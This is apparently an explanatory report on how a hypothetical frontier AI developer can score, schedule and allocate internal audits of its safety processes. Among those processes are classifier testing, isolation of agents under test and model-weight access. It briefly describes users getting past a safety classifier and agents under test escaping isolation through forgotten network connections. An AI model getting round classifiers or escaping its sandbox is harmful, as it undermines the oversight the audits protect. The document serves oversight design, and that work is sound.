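| Unit | Harm at stake | Undetected fault | Audit finds it | Company fixes it | Harm avoided | Per auditor-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-classifier testing | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Isolation of agents under test | 500 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 95 | 1.18 |
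| Release decisions | 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Incident response | 300 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 146 | 1.82 |

Safety-classifier testing has the most at stake of the four processes but comes last in the audit order. The engineers already know that a determined user can get past the classifier, and none of them knows how to prevent it. Auditors would spend 100 days confirming this, and the same engineers would spend weeks answering their questions. That time is better spent on research into stronger classifiers. Incident response has the least at stake, but nobody has ever rehearsed the plan, so it probably contains faults that the company doesn't know about, and most of them would be easy to fix.

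A team that wants to avoid an audit can abuse this reasoning by describing its weakness as well known and unfixable. Before postponing the audit, the chief audit executive should check that the board has read a written description of the weakness and decided to accept it. If the board hasn't, an audit finding could still change what the company does. Even when nobody can repair the classifier, the company can restrict who may use the model's hacking abilities, and that should count as a fix. The known weakness also increases the harm that a failure in incident response could cause, because more attacks will reach the response team.

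The formula leaves out some benefits of audits. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that when US workplace-safety inspectors cited a firm under a particular rule, injuries related to that hazard fell, but so did a wider range of injuries. They took this as a sign that inspections make managers pay more attention to safety in general. An audit of weight access might likewise lead the security team to tidy up systems the audit didn't cover. Even an audit that finds no faults gives the board better reason to rely on the process.

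The formula does guard against an audit team that only looks for faults it can easily prove. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes how the US tax authority audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, because computer records make mistakes in those claims easy to show, though little money is at stake. If the authority instead audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits might find nothing and the tenth might bring in $500,000. An internal audit team that takes pride in its number of findings faces the same temptation, since missing signatures are easier to find than a flaw in how agents are isolated.

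### Evidence from workplace inspections

The most useful evidence on whether scores pick the right targets comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Together with state agencies, OSHA oversees about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA chose some inspections by lottery.

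Each year, OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. The rates were two years old by the time inspectors used them. Where a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset. This let Johnson and colleagues compare the chosen workplaces with similar ones that were not chosen, using 16,141 entries on the lists for 2001 to 2010. The comparison was imperfect because, within four years, inspectors from the programme had visited only 78% of the chosen workplaces and had also visited 28% of the others.

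An inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries per workplace over five years. Conversable Economist reports that the researchers valued this reduction at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times its cost.

They then asked how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections and a different rule for choosing workplaces.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to OSHA's programme |
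|---|---|
| OSHA's own: a lottery among workplaces with high injury rates two years earlier | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction from an inspection, as predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

The last rule corresponds to scoring the audit. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, the same researchers point out that inspections would not necessarily do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records. They estimate that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade.

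But the simple rule achieved most of the gain. Conversable Economist attributes this to injury rates varying from year to year. A firm that has one bad episode in 20 years, and quickly corrects the cause, may still top the list two years later, when an inspector has little left to improve. A four-year record better identifies firms with a lasting problem. The predictive rules also rank workplaces by number of injuries, while OSHA ranked them by rate per worker. Ranking by number favours large sites, where one visit can protect more people, which may explain part of the predictive rules' advantage.

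All three alternatives are simulations, since OSHA never used them. To avoid overstating the models' accuracy, the researchers built them on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. They also trained the models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those for 2007 to 2010, with similar results. The models predicted injuries well, explaining about 70% of the variation between workplaces. Nobody can check the predicted benefit of inspecting a single workplace in the same way, because no workplace is both inspected and left uninspected in the same year.

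The injury figures came from the employers, who might have under-reported to avoid a visit. The researchers looked for a suspicious cluster of workplaces just below the cut-off for the list and found none. Workplaces just above the cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but those that were not inspected did not become safer. These results may not hold inside an AI company, because OSHA's cut-offs changed from year to year and workplaces did not learn they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The eight teams at the invented developer, by contrast, will know how the chief audit executive scores them and will probably help to supply the scores.

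### When the worst harm has never happened

Johnson and colleagues had thousands of workplaces and many injuries to learn from. The hypothetical developer has eight processes and no catastrophes, so it cannot train a model to predict where one will start, and the figure of 2.2 is not an estimate of how much it would gain by trying. It can still give more weight to a longer record than to the latest bad event. The auditor should look at which processes have had repeated trouble over several quarters, giving less weight to records from models that the company no longer runs. This applies even after an embarrassing jailbreak, when managers will want to audit the classifier next.

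Near misses can partly make up for the lack of catastrophes to learn from. They are most informative when the control that failed would also have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. For example, if an agent under test reaches an outside website through a forgotten connection, isolation has failed just as it would in a harmful escape, even if the agent does nothing there. But if a customer tricks the model into swearing, the auditor learns little about whether a state could steal the weights.

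Raw counts of near misses are misleading because a team with good logs will report more of them than a team that doesn't notice them, so a score based on counts would rate the careful team as riskier. The auditor should treat a count of zero as unknown until there is evidence that the team would have noticed a near miss. Exercises can provide that evidence. For example, the security team could try to copy a dummy file of model weights without permission and see whether anyone raises an alarm. A few such attempts each quarter would give the weight-access process a track record, which it might otherwise lack until someone tried to steal the real weights.

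Past findings have a similar gap, because an unaudited process has no findings. Its rating for past findings should therefore start in the middle of the scale or higher, as in the weighted sum for incident response. Serious findings that are still open are a better sign of danger than a long list of repaired ones.

Findings by other inspectors can also inform a risk score. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* compared sites that the US environmental regulator considered a problem with sites it had not chosen to inspect. Judged by OSHA's penalties, which depend on the likelihood and gravity of harm from each violation, workplace conditions were on average more than five times as severe at the problem sites. Pollution and workplace injuries have different direct causes, so the link is probably the quality of management. For an AI developer, poor results in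 a privacy review or an ordinary security certification might be a reason to raise the score of a safety process under the same manager. The adjustment should be small at most, because the evidence comes from factories and similar sites.

None of these substitutes can show that a process with a score of 8 is twice as likely to contribute to a disaster as one with a score of 4. The chief audit executive can still check whether audits of high-scoring processes find more serious faults than audits of low-scoring ones, provided the team sometimes audits a low-scoring process. With a handful of audits a year, it will take several years to see a pattern, and the processes will have changed in the meantime, so the comparison can expose a badly wrong score but can't fine-tune the weights.

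## Turning a risk score into an audit interval

A risk score ranks the processes, but the chief audit executive still has to decide how many months can pass between audits of the same process. Internal auditors usually start from customary intervals. Gomez and colleagues report that these are every year for high-risk areas, every 12 to 24 months for moderate-risk areas, and every 24 to 36 months for low-risk areas.

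### Where the customary bands come from

Gomez and colleagues attribute these bands to the IIA's 2024 Standards, though they also note that the IIA prescribes no fixed intervals. The IIA's planning guide, which is advice and not part of the mandatory rules, gives nearly the same figures, but only as an example.

| Risk rating | Gomez and colleagues | The IIA's planning guide |
|---|---|---|
| High | Every 12 months | At least yearly, or every 12 to 18 months |
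| Moderate | Every 12 to 24 months | Every 19 to 24 months |
| Low | Every 24 to 36 months | Every 25 to 36 months, or not at all |

The IIA published the same figures in 2020, three years before OpenAI's first safety framework. When the IIA replaced that edition in July 2025, it cut its example of a long-term audit plan from seven years to three but kept the bands the same. Neither edition gives a calculation or a study to support the bands. The bands are a convention from ordinary companies, and a chief audit executive can depart from them as long as the audit plan follows from a risk assessment.

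A frontier developer has good reason to depart from them. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train AI models doubles about every six months, and that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. If the invented developer keeps that pace, it will release three models between two yearly audits. Rapid hiring also creates new teams and reporting lines between audits. Anthropic, for example, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025.

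The IIA's guide also describes plans with no preset intervals. The auditors reassess risk continuously and always audit the process with the highest current risk next. This lets the plan adapt as risks change, but a process that never reaches the top of the ranking may never get an audit.

### Four frequencies compared

Gomez and colleagues compare four options for how often to audit an area.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost | Where it fits best |
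|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Predictable, and staff can sustain it | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit | Governance, and system controls that seldom change |
| Half-yearly or quarterly | Faults stay hidden for less time | A heavy load on auditors and on the teams they audit | Model-level audits, and the fastest-changing system controls |
| Unplanned | A focused answer within six to eight weeks | Only limited assurance, and other work has to wait | Any level, after a serious surprise |
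| Continuous | Problems show up almost at once | Monitoring tools, specialists to maintain them, and sensitive data to protect | System controls, and some technical signals from models |

Half-yearly and quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because a formal audit takes weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a major incident, when repeated audits can confirm that a fix still works after later changes to the model.

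A developer can combine these options, and probably should. An unplanned review addresses one urgent question and does not replace the regular audit. Continuous auditing does not replace periodic audits either, since someone has to check that the automated tests work. The chief audit executive therefore still has to set an interval for scheduled audits. Gomez and colleagues match the options to types of control by reasoning about how fast each type changes, but they give no method for choosing between a six-month and a twelve-month interval for a particular process.

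### Calculating an interval

In the 1960s, the reliability researchers Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan studied how often to check equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Frequent checks cost money, but with infrequent checks a failure stays in place for longer. A simplified version of their reasoning works for audits. It needs four estimates:

- c, the cost of one audit
- r, the number of new serious faults that arise in a year
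- d, the cost of leaving one fault undetected for a year
- q, the probability that an audit finds a fault that is there

T is the interval between audits, in years. Auditing every T years costs c/T a year. New faults arise at random moments, so on average a fault appears halfway through an interval and waits T/2 for the next audit. That audit may miss it, in which case it waits another full interval. It takes 1/q audits on average to find a fault, which adds 1/q − 1 intervals to the wait. The average fault therefore lasts T × (1/q − 1/2) years, and the total is:

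yearly cost = c/T + r × d × T × (1/q − 1/2)

As T gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

best T = √( c / (r × d × (1/q − 1/2)) )

At the invented developer, an audit of the isolation of agents under test takes 80 auditor-days. Suppose that a new serious fault arises every two years on average, so r is 0.5, and that the board considers a year with such a fault undetected to be as bad as losing 640 auditor-days, about three auditors' work for a year. If audits found every fault, the best interval would be 8.5 months. With a 70% chance of finding a fault, it is 6.2 months, which the developer's list rounds to six.

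Auditing isolation every 6.2 months takes 154 auditor-days a year, and undetected faults do harm equivalent to another 154, for a total of 308. If the developer followed the customary band and audited isolation once a year, the total would be 377, or 22% more.

The staff time counted for an audit, c, should include the time of the people being audited. If the engineers who run the test environments also lose 80 days to each audit, c doubles to 160 days and the best interval grows to 8.8 months.

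Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the estimates do. If faults arise four times as often, so that r rises from 0.5 to 2, the best interval halves, from 6.2 months to 3.1. The total cost also changes slowly near its minimum, so an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises it by only 25%. The chief audit executive could therefore misjudge d by a factor of four and add no more than 25% to the total cost. This is reassuring, since nobody has measured r, d or q at a frontier developer. However, an interval four times too long more than doubles the total cost.

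### Setting the other intervals

Once the chief audit executive and the board have agreed on an interval for one process, they can scale that interval for the others. If another process has a quarter of the expected harm (r × d), and its audits cost as much and are as likely to find a fault, its interval should be twice as long. If it has one ninth of the expected harm, the interval should be three times as long. This only works with explicit estimates of harm, not with ratings.

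Audit intervals customarily range from 12 months for high-risk processes to 36 months for low-risk ones. By this rule, that threefold range would suit a company whose high-risk processes carry about nine times the expected harm of its low-risk ones. The difference in expected harm between managing access to model weights and running the staff channel for safety concerns could be far larger. If it is, a company that uses the customary intervals will audit its riskiest processes too rarely, its least risky ones too often, or both.

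The same calculation explains why incident response has a desired interval of 24 months, even though it offered the most harm avoided per auditor-day of the four processes scored earlier. It scored highest because faults have probably built up in the unrehearsed plan, and an early audit should remove them. After that, only new faults matter, and these develop slowly in a written plan with a stable team.

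Suppose incident response develops one new serious fault every ten years and its audits find 90% of faults. The harm at stake was three fifths of that for isolation, so d is 384. The formula then gives an interval of 22 months. A more cautious board could audit incident response every year, which by this calculation would cost only 19% more.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats each new fault as a separate loss. This is reasonable while r × T, the number of new faults expected between two audits, is well below 1. But if one fault already lets agents get out, a second does little extra damage, so the formula overstates the benefit of frequent audits when faults arise quickly. With r at 2 and audits that find every fault, the formula gives an interval of 4.2 months, but the best interval is 5.8 months if a second fault adds no harm.

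With even faster change, regular audits stop being worthwhile. After an audit that finds and clears every fault, the next fault arises in 1/r years on average. At eight new faults a year, that is an eighth of a year, and avoiding a fault for that long is worth 640/8 = 80 auditor-days, which is exactly what the audit takes. Above that rate, audits on any schedule take more auditor-days than their benefit is worth, although the formula still gives an interval of about two months. The developer would do better to redesign the process or test it automatically.

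A low value of q can also make the formula recommend too short an interval. The formula assumes that each audit has a fresh 70% chance of finding a fault. Suppose instead that auditors find the same 70% of faults every time and miss the rest, however often they repeat the audit, because their method does not cover them. Only the detectable faults should then count towards r, and the best interval for isolation becomes 10.1 months instead of 6.2. If the auditors suspect such a blind spot, changing the method or the auditor will help more than auditing more often.

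Faults that the company cannot fix cause the same problem. If the chief audit executive entered the safety classifier's known weakness as a fault that audits almost never clear, the formula would give an audit interval of only a few weeks. Such faults belong outside the calculation, with the other weaknesses the board has decided to accept.

Other people may find a fault before the auditors do. If the engineers notice isolation faults after a month on average, each fault does harm equivalent to about 53 auditor-days, or about 27 auditor-days a year at one fault every two years. Half-yearly audits take 160 auditor-days a year, so they cannot be worthwhile just for finding those faults. The auditors should first check the engineers' claim that they notice faults this quickly, for example by planting a harmless fault and timing how long it takes someone to report it.

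The most serious problem is irreversible harm. The formula minimises average cost, so it treats a small yearly loss and a rare disaster alike if their averages match. But a company that discovers its model weights have been stolen cannot get them back. For such harms, the board could instead start from the chance of disaster it is willing to accept.

Suppose weight access develops faults as often as isolation does, auditors are equally good at finding them, and a fault left open for a year carries a 5% chance of theft. With audits every 6.2 months, the chance of theft through an undetected fault is 1.2% a year. If the board will accept only 0.5%, audits have to happen every 2.6 months, which would take 371 auditor-days a year for this one process. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights might reduce the risk at much lower cost.

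### How fast a clean result ages

The board can also use the fault rate to judge how far it can still rely on an old audit. If new faults arise at a steady rate r, the chance that none has arisen within time t of the audit is exp(−r × t).

| Time since the audit | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| 6 months | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 12 months | 90% | 61% | 14% |
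| 24 months | 82% | 37% | 2% |

A year-old clean audit is still good evidence of the current state of a slow-changing process, but it is almost useless for a process that develops two new faults a year.

The table assumes that the process had no faults on the day of the audit, which is optimistic. In the earlier scoring example, isolation had a 30% chance of an undetected fault, and an audit had a 70% chance of finding it. A clean result leaves an 11% chance that the auditors missed a fault. The board should therefore start from 89% confidence, which falls to 54% after a year at r = 0.5.

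Auditors can begin to estimate r from their own findings if they record when each fault arose as well as when they found it. The logs may show, for example, that someone opened an internet connection in March and forgot about it. Three such faults in six years suggest a rate of 0.5 a year. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.5, so the best interval for auditing isolation is between roughly 4 and 14 months.

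Most faults follow changes, so they do not arise at a steady rate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. An audit of isolation might conclude that agents cannot reach the internet, provided that nobody adds a network connection or gives the agents new tools. If an engineer adds a connection two weeks later, that conclusion lapses, whatever the date of the next audit. Stated assumptions are more informative than an expiry date, but somebody has to watch for the changes, or the board will go on relying on a finding that has lapsed.

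### Calendar dates or model releases

If faults follow changes, a developer might audit its processes when they change instead of on fixed dates. Homewood and colleagues compare three ways to time an external review of a safety framework, and most of their reasoning also applies to internal audits.

A company can commission reviews whenever it chooses. This is convenient for a company that is just starting, but it may choose times when it expects a good result, and outsiders cannot be confident that another review will follow. Homewood and colleagues call these reviews "ad-hoc". Gomez and colleagues use the same term for reviews that follow an incident or another surprise, which leave the company less freedom to choose a time when it expects a good result.

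With fixed dates, the board and outsiders can see when a review is late. Staff know the dates too, and may change how they work when a review is near. The chief audit executive can limit this by announcing the quarter of an audit but not the day. Completely random timing would go too far, because even with the same number of audits a year, and audits that find every fault, the average fault would go undetected for a full interval instead of half of one.

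Reviews tied to events, such as a planned release or a major incident, make this temporary good behaviour useful, because staff take the most care when a new model is about to be released. But the review may delay the release, and companies are likely to resist that. A developer with many models could also face one review after another, while problems that develop in a quiet period could go unreviewed.

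Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even for companies that put compliance ahead of cost, because the benefit of more frequent reviews may not justify the burden. They are describing an outside firm's review of compliance with the whole safety framework. An internal audit of one process is a much smaller job, so auditing the isolation of agents every six months is compatible with their advice.

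Tying audits to releases is most useful where new releases make old findings unreliable. Suppose each new model has a 15% chance of creating a serious fault in capability evaluation, perhaps because it can do things that the existing tests don't measure. If a developer releases three models in a year, the chance of no new fault is 61%. If it releases six, the chance falls to 38%, but a yearly schedule would still include only one audit.

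Of the invented developer's eight processes, capability evaluation, safety-classifier testing and release decisions change most with each release. A release is too late to trigger audits of isolation, weight access and monitoring of internal use, because the risks they address begin as soon as the company has trained a model. Better triggers would be a new test environment or the first internal use of a more capable model. Incident response and the staff channel depend little on any single model, so calendar dates suit them.

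If a developer releases a model every 110 days, auditing capability evaluation at every release would take about 330 auditor-days a year. Auditing at every second release would halve that time and leave about seven months between audits. A maximum gap of, say, nine months would ensure that audits continue if releases slow down. The auditors could avoid delaying a launch by watching the evaluation team test the new model instead of starting after the tests.

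### Deeper audits or more frequent ones

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose also differ in how continuous the auditing is. An AAL-1 engagement is a snapshot, and they warn that its conclusions have "a short half-life". An AAL-2 audit includes some monitoring, in which the auditor verifies that the system examined is the one the company has deployed. At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays on and reviews major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen. AAL-4 adds several independent teams and inspections at short notice.

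At the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, developers mostly don't need to choose an interval between audits, because the auditors are there permanently. Neither level is available yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

Until then, a developer has to choose between infrequent deep audits and more frequent shallow ones. Suppose one deep audit a year costs the same as two shallow ones. If the deep audit finds 90% of faults, the average fault lasts 7.3 months. If each shallow audit finds 50%, the average fault lasts 9 months. The two shallow audits do better only if each finds more than about 58% of faults. They do worse if both miss the same faults, which is likely when the auditors mainly read documents and rely on what the company tells them.

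The evidence from a deep audit starts to age before the audit is finished. If an audit takes four months and the process develops two new faults a year, something the auditors checked on the first day has only about a 51% chance of still being free of new faults when they finish. Auditors should therefore test the fastest-changing controls last, just before they write the report.

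## Fitting audits into limited capacity without leaving gaps

The invented developer wants more auditing than its auditors can do. Multiplying each unit's auditor-days by the number of audits a year gives the yearly need:

| Auditable unit | Auditor-days per audit | Desired interval (months) | Auditor-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | 100 | 6 | 200 |
| Safety-classifier testing | 100 | 12 | 100 |
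| Isolation of agents under test | 80 | 6 | 160 |
| Model-weight access | 80 | 12 | 80 |
| Monitoring of internal model use | 80 | 12 | 80 |
| Incident response | 80 | 24 | 40 |
| Release decisions | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| Staff channel for safety concerns | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **720** |

The internal audit team has 700 auditor-days a year, the work of a little over three people. The chief audit executive holds back a quarter of that, 175 days, for unplanned reviews. A review that occupies one auditor full-time for six to eight weeks uses 30 to 40 days, so the reserve covers four or five such reviews. The remaining 525 days are not enough for the scheduled audits, which need 720.

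### Sharing out the shortage

If each desired interval is the best one for its process, stretching all eight intervals by the same factor does less harm than keeping two processes at six-month intervals and taking the whole cut from the other six.

If a process audited at its best interval needs n auditor-days a year, its undetected faults also cause harm equivalent to n auditor-days a year. If the chief audit executive multiplies the interval by k, the process needs n/k auditor-days and the harm becomes n × k. The executive has to choose a k for each process that minimises total harm while keeping total auditor-days at 525. The processes would need 720 auditor-days at their best intervals, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, total auditor-days multiplied by total harm is at least 720², and equals it only when every k is the same. Harm is therefore smallest when k is 720/525 = 1.37 for every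 process, which makes total harm equivalent to 720²/525 = 987 auditor-days.

Moving one auditor-day at a time leads to the same result. An extra day spent auditing a process prevents k² days' worth of harm, where k is the factor by which its audit interval has been stretched. If the two six-month processes keep their intervals, the other six stretch by a factor of 2.18. Moving a day from one of the two to one of the six then prevents 4.8 days' worth of harm and adds only 1. Moving more days continues to reduce total harm until the stretch factors are equal.

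| Units protected from the cut | Stretch for the others | Harm from undetected faults (in auditor-days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 987 |
| Release decisions | 1.40 | 993 |
| All four with 12-month intervals | 1.87 | 1,084 |
| Both with 6-month intervals | 2.18 | 1,145 |

Suppose the developer must audit release decisions every year. That takes 40 days and leaves 485 for processes that need 680, so the intervals between their audits stretch by a factor of 680/485 = 1.40. Intervals of 6, 12 and 24 months become 8.4, 16.8 and 33.6 months. One fixed date adds very little harm, but several leave much less time for the other audits. The board should therefore check that each fixed date has a reason, such as the board's agreed limit on the chance of theft.

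The reserve causes most of the shortage. With all 700 days on the schedule, the stretch would be only 1.03 and the harm 741. Holding back 175 days adds 247 days' worth of harm, so the reserve is worthwhile only if unplanned reviews prevent at least 1.4 days' worth of harm for each day they take. Hiring one more auditor would cover the gap of 195 days and, on these figures, prevent 267 days' worth of harm, which is a good reason to hire if the company can find someone qualified.

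### A plan for the year

Audit intervals are averages, but a plan has to fit whole audits into quarters. Suppose the auditors examined capability evaluation and safety-classifier testing together late last year and have never audited the other six units. The developer expects to release models in mid-February, early June and late September. Its response engineers run both incident response and the monitoring of internal use, and its evaluation team runs both capability evaluation and classifier testing. The other four units have separate owners.

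| Quarter | Release | Audits (auditor-days) | Checking earlier repairs | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid-February | Incident response (80), staff channel (40) | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | Early June | Isolation of agents (80), release decisions (40) | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | Late September | Capability evaluation (100), monitoring of internal use, first part (30) | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | None | Monitoring of internal use, second part (50), weight access (80) | 5 | 40 |

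Incident response comes first because its plan has probably accumulated faults that are easy to fix. The response engineers then have no audit in the second quarter, before the auditors return to look at monitoring. The audit of release decisions starts in mid-June, once the people who approve releases have finished with the new model, and the auditors can use the records of both releases so far. For capability evaluation, the auditors hold interviews and ask for records in July and August. In September, with the release approaching, they only watch the tests.

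Auditing all eight units once would take 600 days, so classifier testing waits until the following spring, 18 months after its last audit. Capability evaluation will be due again at the same time, nine months after its third-quarter audit, and the auditors can examine the two together. If the two audits fell in different quarters, the evaluation team would face audits in consecutive quarters, because a nine-month cycle leaves only two quarters between audits, and each is next to a quarter with an audit.

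Isolation gets only one audit this year, though its stretched interval calls for about 1.4, because the first year has to leave room for the first audits of other processes. Its next audit is in the first quarter of the following year. If a quarter passes without a trigger, the auditors can use the days held back for triggered audits to start the next scheduled audit early.

### Choosing by risk or by rotation

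Auditors disagree about whether a plan should follow risk scores at all. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, describe three rules for choosing which sites to inspect: pick the suspected worst performers, pick the sites that have waited longest, or pick sites at random. A purely risk-based audit plan follows the first rule, while rotation follows the second and audits every unit in turn, whatever its risk score.

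With 525 days, the hypothetical developer could ignore its risk scores and audit each of its eight units every 13.7 months. If the scores are right, this rotation leaves 1,200 days' worth of harm a year, about 213 more than the 987 left by risk-based intervals stretched to fit the same capacity.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such information can be valuable even when it is poor. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, whereas the regulator's inspectors normally decide where to go.

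Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group, which were assigned extra visits, were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, those emitting at five times the limit, and plants complied only slightly more.

When the inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the random assignment.

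The experiment is mainly about detection. Additional random visits made little difference to compliance because they seldom reached the plants where a visit could change much. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. An inspector who chooses plants on a hunch can still overlook a heavy polluter with a good reputation.

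This second finding matters more inside an AI company. The Gujarat regulator could measure chimney emissions and compare one plant with many others. The developer has eight dissimilar processes and no record of catastrophes, so its risk scores are more likely to be wrong. A purely risk-based plan gives it little chance to discover the errors, because a process that scores low gets no audit and so produces no findings that could raise its score.

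### A longest permitted interval

The usual compromise is to audit riskier units more often but set a maximum interval between audits for every unit, however low its risk score. The longest of these intervals determines the coverage cycle, the time within which the team audits every unit at least once.

For the invented developer, a 24-month limit on the time between audits would affect incident response and the staff channel, which would otherwise go 33.6 months between audits. With release decisions also audited on a fixed yearly date, the intervals for the other five units would lengthen by a factor of 1.46 (620/425). The limit would raise the harm from undetected faults from 993 to 1,004 days' worth a year.

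Suppose the chief audit executive has misjudged the staff channel, and faults in it do ten times as much harm as the score implies. Perhaps managers have been reading the reports before anyone independent sees them, and employees have stopped sending them. Undetected faults in the channel would do 280 days' worth of harm a year at an interval of 33.6 months, and 200 at 24 months. The 24-month limit therefore prevents 80 days' worth of harm a year. The audit also gives the chief audit executive a reason to correct the score, which should shorten the interval to under eight months.

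A maximum interval between audits adds little work here because the list is short and most of its units already need frequent audits. At a company with 300 units, many of them trivial, a 24-month limit could take up most of the auditors' time, so that units are audited in rotation rather than according to risk. Such a company could set different limits for different groups of units, or let auditors meet the limit with a short check of the main controls.

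The limit should also hold in busy years, when the easiest unit to postpone is the one nobody is worried about. Postponing it twice leaves the kind of gap the limit was meant to prevent, so any extension should require the board's approval, a written reason and a new date.

### Drawing some audits by lot

Setting a maximum interval between audits still lets a team work out when it won't be audited. The team responsible for access to model weights, for example, was just audited in the fourth quarter and can expect more than a year without another audit. If some checks are chosen at random, no team can be sure of going that long without one.

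The invented developer could draw one of its eight units at random each quarter for a ten-day check of a few important controls. Every draw should include all eight units, even any the auditors have just finished checking. A given unit would then have a 41% chance of being drawn at least once in a year. The four checks take 40 days, which could come out of the reserve and leave enough for three or four unplanned reviews. If the team drawn is in its release week, the auditors can start a week later.

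Random checks also produce findings from low-scoring units, which the chief audit executive needs to test the scores. But the evidence from Gujarat is a reason to keep these checks few, because a random visit is usually less useful than a well-chosen one.

### What the prospect of an audit changes

Choosing audits at random is partly meant to influence staff before any auditor arrives. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured this kind of effect in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that they would certainly be audited.

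Once the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. He had also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

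In villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money reported for the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated reduction ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and which works are included, and at the low end it could be due to chance. The 2005 version of *Monitoring Corruption* put the reduction at about eight points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

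The audits worked by deterrence. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had one audit during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first. The auditors eventually reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly run tender (38%) or missing receipts (17%). They rarely found anything that would have proved theft.

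Officials had little fear of prosecution, but auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and voters could remember them. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In these audited villages, estimated missing spending was about 6%.

The audits also seem to have shifted some misconduct into hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the project in audited villages. The average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but he calls the evidence suggestive. Officials under scrutiny might instead have wanted workers they trusted.

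He also tested a cheaper alternative, inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, and the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero. He suspects that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal stake in the amount of gravel. The developer's staff channel may similarly miss shared problems if employees report what affects them and leave the rest to someone else.

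At the invented developer, the prospect of an audit might discourage things that people do knowingly, such as skipping a test to meet a launch date. It will do less to prevent oversights, such as a forgotten internet connection, although engineers who expect an audit may check for them. The effect won't be the same size as in Indonesia, because the villages there went from almost no chance of an audit to certainty, whereas the developer's teams already know that auditors will come and are uncertain only about when.

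Auditors should report serious findings to the board, because the manager responsible has little to worry about if the audit ends in a private memo to them. Auditors should also vary which controls they examine, or staff will learn which ones they can neglect.

### How auditors' schedules affect what they find

Audits can only correct faults that auditors notice, and the order in which auditors work may affect what they notice. Ibanez and Toffel studied local health departments' food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in their day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the end of their usual working day. The researchers checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner kitchens until later, and this did not explain the pattern.

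Each additional violation at one food business also raised the number that inspectors cited at the next by 1.51%. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse since its previous inspection, but not more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

These percentages come from a draft. The published version, Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, uses 12,017 inspections to estimate the most that better scheduling could achieve. If fatigue and time pressure disappeared, and the factors that make inspectors stricter after a bad visit were twice as strong, inspectors would cite about 11% more violations. The estimate assumes that inspectors in a strict mood find real violations they would otherwise have missed. It also relies on ordinary schedules, in which nobody randomised the order of visits.

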